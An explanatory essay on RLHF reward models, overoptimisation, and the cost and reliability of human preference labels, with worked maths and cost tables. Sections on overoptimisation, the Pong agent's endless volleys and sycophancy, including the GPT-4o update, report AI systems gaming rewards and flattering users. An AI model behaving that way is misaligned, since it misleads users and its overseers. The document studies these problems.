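# Reward-model overoptimisation and the cost of human preference labels

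## How preference training works and why labels might limit it

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers train it to give answers that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons, it has errors. Too much training against it leads to overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but each one takes a person's time.

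### From one comparison to a reward model

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. It can then continue almost any passage but has no special tendency to answer a question well. Developers usually begin to correct this by training it on answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that developers go further because good written answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

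One example prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. A person picks the second answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label, or comparison. The label is only a relative judgement. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair may be wrong and the label can still be useful, since it marks which one is less wrong.

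To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. That chance would be 50% with a gap of 0 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Rewards of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, and the zero point is arbitrary.

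The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts words, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P for the answer the person chose. In the example, a person who chose Ramaphosa adds 0.31 to this loss and a person who chose Zuma adds 1.31, so training changes the reward model most where it gave a high probability to the answer the person rejected.

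In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking were strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They had to treat each prompt's pairs as one item. A raw count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much independent information a dataset holds. The last stage of training used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers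 inside a network).

### Two ways of optimising, and a measure of how far they go

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The reference policy is the same model before optimisation starts. There are two common ways to get from the reference policy to the trained one.

Best-of-n needs no further training. The developer draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's parameters. In each of many rounds, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers a little more likely. Best-of-n has to generate extra answers every time somebody uses the model, whereas reinforcement learning needs extra computation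 only during training.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved the policy with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If the two policies are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. If every answer the new policy gives is e (about 2.7) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is 1 nat.

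For best-of-n there is a neat formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible answers by reward and give each its percentile u, from 0 to 1, under the reference policy. A single draw is uniform in u. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The log ratio is then log n + (n − 1) log u, and because log u averages −1/n under that density, the divergence is

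KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model. In the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) put best of 1,000 at about 6 nats and needed best of 60,000 to reach about 10. Each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays close to the original model.

The derivation assumes that no answer comes up twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n picks the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. For long answers, where an exact repeat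 is very unlikely, the formula is a good approximation.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers usually add a penalty. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β penalises divergence more heavily. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability relative to the other therefore rises by a factor of e. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps answers close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n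 for a similar amount of optimisation.

### Why train a reward model at all

Both methods need more scores than people could supply. Best-of-1,000 sampling on 1,000 prompts requires a million scores, which would take a person more than 1,100 hours at four seconds each.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with simulated robots and Atari games, and the present method comes from their solution, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. The agents Christiano and colleagues wanted to train needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they called direct human scoring of all of it "prohibitively expensive". They therefore ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent practised using predicted rewards. In the second, software cut pairs of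 one- to two-second clips from the practice and sent them to a person, who took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The third process refitted the reward model as the answers came in, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an added allowance for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the team estimated that the reward model cut the need for human interaction about a thousandfold.

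The same experiments produced an early case of overoptimisation. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The agent maximised that part, learning to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless volleys.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, training models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Labellers had to read a post to judge its summaries, which takes longer than watching a two-second clip, and the dataset of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours to label.

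### Scaling laws in pretraining

Whether labels are a bottleneck depends on how much each additional batch improves performance. The way to study this comes from pretraining, where researchers have found scaling laws, simple formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and computation, provided the other two were not in short supply. For parameters N, the law is L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent is about 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation.

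*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, calculates that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. Scaling laws became influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could predict the performance of a large model from smaller ones. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later revised the details, fitting the loss to the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of compute because it was trained on four times as much data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem,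 since the slope can differ from one regime to another.

### The argument that labels are the limit

For preference training, a pessimist can argue as follows.

1. Optimising against a reward model improves answers only as far as the reward model is accurate.
2. The accuracy of a reward model grows slowly with the number of preference labels.
3. Labels cost human time, which does not get cheaper as computing does.

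If all this is true, the supply of human judgement limits how fast preference training can progress, and extra computing power will not speed it up much.

The dependence on accuracy is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They measured true quality rising and then falling as optimisation continued. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, looked for the same limit in a more practical setting, using more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. Performance improved quickly at the start of reinforcement learning, but after that more training data brought only marginal gains, although the reward kept rising. They concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining and named inaccurate reward models as a possible cause.

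They named the optimisation method as another possible cause of the plateau, and one of their results suggests they are right. Performance on reasoning tasks rose considerably more when they used their reward models to pick the best of n answers than when they trained the policy with PPO. The reward models evidently held useful information that PPO training did not extract. The reward model therefore explains only part of the plateau.

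Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling their labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons (the label budget) and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows (the divergence budget). When log M is smaller, the gain therefore grows very slowly as labels are added.

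Slow growth alone would not make labels a bottleneck. Pretraining also has poor returns, but developers kept paying for it because they could buy more computation and text. The argument therefore depends on the claim about human time to distinguish labels from pretraining. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling, and remarked that further savings on labels would soon stop mattering much. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data probably costs more than computation for today's leading language models. Labels also lose value over time. Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it, which means that a dataset becomes less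 useful each time the model changes.

The main replies are that well-chosen comparisons are more useful than random ones, that a language model can judge in place of a person (AI feedback), and that an automatic check of the answer can replace a learned reward in fields like mathematics and programming.

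## What human preference labels cost

A preference label can cost as little as ten cents, but if the label compares two long reports that only an expert can judge, the reading alone could cost several hundred dollars. Most of the difference comes from how long the labeller needs to make the comparison. Developers also pay to find and train labellers, and for labels they later throw away.

### How a label is made

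Developers mostly find labellers through freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, or through firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI that recruit and manage large workforces. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a language model to answer questions by browsing the web, got about a quarter of its human data from 10 Upwork contractors and the rest from 46 Surge AI contractors. Five people produced about half of the total.

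Screening labellers can be elaborate. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts. Finally, they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They looked for about 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6 out of 7, though the final choice was subjective. The WebGPT team instead gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand.

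Labellers need written guidelines because one answer can be more helpful than another but less truthful. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. They made an exception for an answer that is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. When collecting the training data, however, they had told labellers to put helpfulness first. The same person could therefore label the same pair differently under the two instructions, and a developer that rewrites its guidelines may have to pay for new labels.

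Calibration checks that labellers apply the guidelines as the researchers intend. For WebGPT, researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves, gave the same tasks to every labeller and tracked how often people agreed. They paid by the hour instead of by the task, which gives labellers less reason to rush.

A labeller reads a prompt and its answers and chooses between them only after all this. Many interfaces also ask how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, although developers often reduce the reply to a simple choice before training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to give more detail, scoring overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice.

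Labelling firms deliver labels in batches so the buyer can check them and correct the instructions. Lambert describes a fairly small six-week contract worth about $500,000. The buyer spends the first weeks on further calibration and expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a buyer discards a fifth of its labels, a price of $1 per label becomes $1.25 per usable label. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never goes into a final model.

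### Volumes and staffing

The InstructGPT contractors' rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers they ranked per prompt. Ranking requires less reading per pair. A labeller who ranks nine answers reads nine texts and produces 36 pairs, while one who compares two answers reads two texts to produce one pair. However, the 36 pairs are correlated, so they give less information than 36 separate comparisons would.

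Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 2023, in 14 stages. There has been little public information about the leading developers since then. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and teach their models' values, found nothing further on OpenAI's labellers for GPT-4 or later work. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent human datasets that developers have released are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. One of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 40,000 comparisons.

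*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of openly released reward models, is the best-documented recent effort and had a much smaller labelling staff than InstructGPT. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total. An automatic process then selected tens of millions more, so people checked only a small fraction of the final data.

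### The price of a comparison

The lowest recent price is for a task simpler than comparison. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people on Prolific £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. Labelling the 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, including a platform fee that added a third to the wages. This paid for about 19 seconds of work per comment.

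Comparing two chatbot answers usually costs more. The Skywork team estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute can read about 40 words in 10 seconds, so the fastest labels must come from very short answers or from people who did not read to the end.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for one human annotation of any kind. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per human comparison, against one or two cents for a pair that language models write and judge. The human price comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. That price covers only the labellers' pay, not screening, calibration or the researchers' time. A developer commissioning new labels in 2026 should therefore expect to pay more.

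The available figures for experts are hourly rates, so the cost of an expert comparison depends on how many minutes it takes. Lee (2026), in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on the price of data, gives a range of $75 to more than $200 an hour. The numbers come from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models and has an interest in advertising high rates.

### Why the price rises with the task

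Reading two 500-word answers takes about 4 minutes at 250 words a minute, which costs $2 at $30 an hour. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can produce far longer documents. Reading two 20,000-word agent reports takes 160 minutes and costs $80 at the same rates. The table extends the calculation to Mercor's rates for experts.

| Length of each answer | Time to read both | At $30 an hour | At $75 an hour | At $200 an hour |
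|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 4 minutes | $2 | $5 | $13 |
| 5,000 words | 40 minutes | $20 | $50 | $133 |
| 20,000 words | 160 minutes | $80 | $200 | $533 |

These sums cover only the reading. To judge which of two reports is right, a labeller may also have to run the code, open the cited documents or redo a calculation. If these checks take twice as long as the reading, the $80 label would cost $240. Skimming would cut the cost, but a labeller who skims can miss the error that should have decided the choice.

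Buyers pay the labelling firm's share on top of wages. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. Mercor's customers therefore pay about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor earns.

Computing is getting cheaper, but the price of a useful label tends to rise as models improve, because developers stop needing the easy comparisons first. Lambert, who has bought such data himself, predicts this rise in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that developers will keep buying human data as long as experts can reliably do tasks that models can only attempt, and that these tasks push prices up.

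The total for a dataset is the price multiplied by the number of labels:

| Number of labels | At $1 each | At $10 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |

One dollar per label is a realistic price for general labellers reading short answers. An expert reading the same answers could cost $10, and $100 would pay for an ordinary labeller to read two long agent reports or an expert to read two 5,000-word answers. A university group might manage 10,000 labels at $1 each but would struggle at $100. For the largest developers, even the most expensive entry, $100 million, is small. It is about 0.3% of the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

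### Do labels cost more than computing?

That percentage is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's claim that human data probably costs more than computation for leading models. They compared the estimated 2024 revenue of the major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported cost of the computing used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. They also found that labelling costs had grown by a factor of 88 since 2023, while computing costs had grown by a factor of 1.3.

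The two totals cover very different things. A labelling firm's revenue includes everything it sold to any customer during the year, while the computing total includes only final training runs. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out earlier research and the building of data centres, and those omissions are large. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-4, with experiments and staff counted. Research staff alone made up 29% to 49% of that cost. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. Scale AI forecast $2 billion in revenue from all its customers that year.

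Adding up labelling firms' revenue may also count some money twice. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the industry. If Scale's customers paid for such engineers and Scale then paid Mercor, both companies' revenue includes payment for the same work.

This money also buys things other than preference labels. Lambert divides the industry's work for language models into written instructions, preferences and evaluations. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a business that builds custom tests for companies and software environments in which AI agents practise office work. Public figures do not separate out preference labels, so the 3.1 is at best an estimate for all kinds of human data.

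The factor of 88 cannot describe the whole industry. Zhu and Kang quote revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024. Even if all the labelling firms together took in $3 billion that year, a generous guess, growth by a factor of 88 would put their combined 2023 revenue at only $34 million. Scale AI alone almost certainly earned more than that, since by early 2024 it was valued at nearly $14 billion and organised the work of hundreds of thousands of people. The number looks much more like the growth of Mercor, which started in 2023 from almost nothing. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor largely drives the result and do not expect such growth to last.

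*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a still larger ratio, putting the cost of training data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The data cost is an estimate of what it would take to pay people to write a model's entire training text from scratch. The estimate is part of an argument about fair pay for writers and has no bearing on what developers spend on labels.

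Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put Handshake's AI-training revenue at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million. Surge AI had passed $1 billion a year by mid-2025, according to a Reuters story cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Adding Scale AI's forecast of $2 billion brings the four firms' total to about $6 billion a year. Some of this comes from buyers outside the United States. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which cites Forbes.

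Six billion dollars is a rough sum, since it mixes dates and includes a forecast, but it is less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on training in 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), about 16 times what Mercor received from all foundation-model companies in the same six months. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of running models for customers, so the ratio for training alone would be lower. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that computing is the company's largest operating expense.

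Spending on computing and spending on human data are both growing fast. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Mercor expects its revenue to reach a rate of $2.8 billion a year by the end of 2026. If it gets there steadily, its revenue for the year will be about $1.8 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure or a little more. So even one of the fastest-growing labelling firms is only keeping pace with its customers' spending on computing, and from a much lower base. Lambert had already called human data cheap compared with processors in his newsletter article, and the 2026 figures support him for the largest developers.

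Zhu and Kang's argument is stronger for small projects. *Balancing the Budget* describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. The computing cost less than a fiftieth of a cent per example. Human annotation at 50 cents per example would have cost almost 3,000 times as much. Two reinforcement-learning projects that Zhu and Kang examined show a similar pattern. When somebody else has paid for pretraining, human data can easily be the largest expense, which helps explain why many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

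### Delay and the scarcity of experts

Collecting labels takes time, even for a developer with plenty of money. At 4 minutes each, a million labels take about 67,000 hours, a year's work for 33 full-time people. At 160 minutes each, they take 2.7 million hours, a year's work for more than 1,300 people. The Skywork team, at its pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, would have needed six to ten years to collect a million.

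Hiring more people shortens the wait only if enough of them can do the work. Mercor reports more than five million experts in its network, but far fewer can judge a proof in a particular branch of mathematics. Lambert writes that buyers must book labellers for mathematical reasoning or programming weeks ahead, and that labelling firms schedule people much as AI laboratories schedule jobs on their computers. A buyer whose model is late cannot simply move the booking. Firms also tend to favour large or famous customers, so a newcomer may have trouble getting data quickly at any price. Lambert adds that some firms delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

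Delay also makes the labels less useful, because the model keeps changing. Lambert saw this at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, when his team bought human preferences for the first time. The contract ran for six weeks, and the team planned for the data to be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth. But the team was not ready to make good use of the data, and test results barely changed. The deliveries continued, and the team spent the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

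Relying on a few suppliers can also cause delays. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July.

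## How reliable human preference labels are

A human preference label can mark the worse answer as the better one. A tired or hurried labeller may make a random error and would choose differently on another day. Two careful labellers may disagree without either being mistaken, for example because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. Most labellers may also make the same mistake, such as choosing a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Buying more labels for the same pair of answers corrects only the random errors.

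### How often people agree

The simplest check is to give two people the same pair of answers and count how often they choose the same one. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The Ouyang and Stiennon teams both did this with their paid labellers, and Stiennon's team also labelled pairs themselves. Newer figures come from *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, and *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a study of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang's team report Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

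| Task | Whose choices | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to varied instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced the training data | About 40 contractors | 72.6% |
| The same | Labellers who produced none of it | A separate group | 77.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers with each other | Shared pairs in a corpus of about 65,000 | 72% |
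| Reddit summaries from one small model | Labellers with researchers | The pairs researchers labelled most | 77% |
| The same | Researchers with each other | The same | 73% |
| Answers from two language models (*TaP*) | Labellers with each other | 300 pairs | Nearly 80% |
| Chatbot answers, MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Labellers with each other | 10,000 pairs, 4 labellers each | Kappa 0.27 |
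| Chatbot answers, HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Labellers with each other | 12,000 pairs, 3 to 5 labellers each | Kappa 0.39 |

The researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the labellers they had hired, so the disagreements probably came from hard comparisons rather than careless labelling. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%. It was highest when the best labellers compared a human-written summary with one from a weaker model, and lowest when the least proficient compared two summaries from the same trained policy. The low figure is awkward for developers, because they want labels on the trained policy's own answers.

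The rate at which labellers agree does not directly show how often they are right. If every pair has a better answer and each labeller independently picks it with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, 72% agreement means that each labeller is right about 83% of the time. But labellers can also agree because the same feature of an answer misled them both, or disagree because their tastes differ, even though neither is wrong.

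### Random error and the value of repeated labels

The clearest evidence of random error comes from people who judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two datasets of scores out of 100 in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they found 683 cases of one person scoring two nearly identical exchanges, and in a fifth of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it. Repeating a score out of 100 is harder than repeating a choice between two answers, so these figures probably overstate the random error in comparisons.

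The standard remedy is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose three labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Tripling the cost therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Further gains are expensive.

| Labellers per pair | Chance that the majority is right |
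|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% |
| 15 | 95.0% |

A developer can save a little money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. This gives the same majority label as always asking three people, but takes an average of 2.42 labels per pair instead of three.

Stiennon and colleagues tried majority voting on pairs that several people had labelled. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right, the calculation above would predict 81% for the majority. But the researchers also made mistakes, and if they were about as accurate as the labellers, the prediction falls to 78%. The observed 77% is close to what independent errors would produce.

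Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible. A rough calculation supports this choice. One bit is the information in a certain answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A label that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits about which answer is better, and a majority of three such labels carries 0.25 bits. Three single labels on three different pairs carry 0.36 bits, so the same money buys more information when each label goes to a different pair. Stiennon and colleagues also found that labels people gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better to keep, and that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

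All this assumes that labelling errors are equally likely in either direction, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing inconsistent labellers produces a better reward model.

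### When people want different things

Zhang and colleagues found that labellers chose different answers, with at least one of them having a clear preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. In one, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable person could want either. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual mistakes and other errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. These figures rest on the researchers' guesses about the labellers' reasons, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, but they attributed far more disagreements to length, which is a matter of taste, than to errors.

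Voting removes this kind of disagreement from the dataset. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, a vote among enough labellers will almost always pick it. Keeping every individual label preserves the 60–40 split, and a Bradley–Terry reward model that fitted the split accurately would favour the short answer only slightly, with a reward gap of 0.41. But Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every label favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed. One large reward model from the Skywork series gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning when labellers agreed, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

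Even a reward model that reproduced the 60–40 split could not distinguish a population with two firm opinions from one in which everybody is nearly indifferent. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer, which were better at identifying divisive pairs. The answers on offer may also be too alike for people to express their differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that language models' default answers vary much less than people's preferences do. The project released a dataset from five countries, with several labellers for the same prompt and written reasons for their choices.

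### Errors that most labellers share

Adding labellers makes the majority label less reliable when each labeller is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, each labeller might have only a 40% chance of choosing a correct answer over a smoother but wrong one. The majority of three labellers would then be right 35% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 21% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels can learn the mistakes that people make consistently, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs.

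The best-known suspected biases in preference labels are towards answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found a general bias towards long answers, even though individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human comparisons in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

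*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how people respond to sycophantic answers. In the first, participants read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong. They took that person's side and read an AI answer that either endorsed the behaviour or did not. In the second, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, but those answers reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in the first and 10% in the second. The result applies most directly to ratings from users themselves, because a paid labeller judging a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

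A small labeller bias towards answers that agree with a user's false belief can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs if the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average. As a rough illustration, suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward gap is then about 0.405. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by exp(0.405/0.1), or nearly 60. If 10% of the reference policy's answers agreed with the false belief, about 86% of the trained policy's answers would. The effect disappears if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, and it reverses if labellers prefer the correction.

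### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

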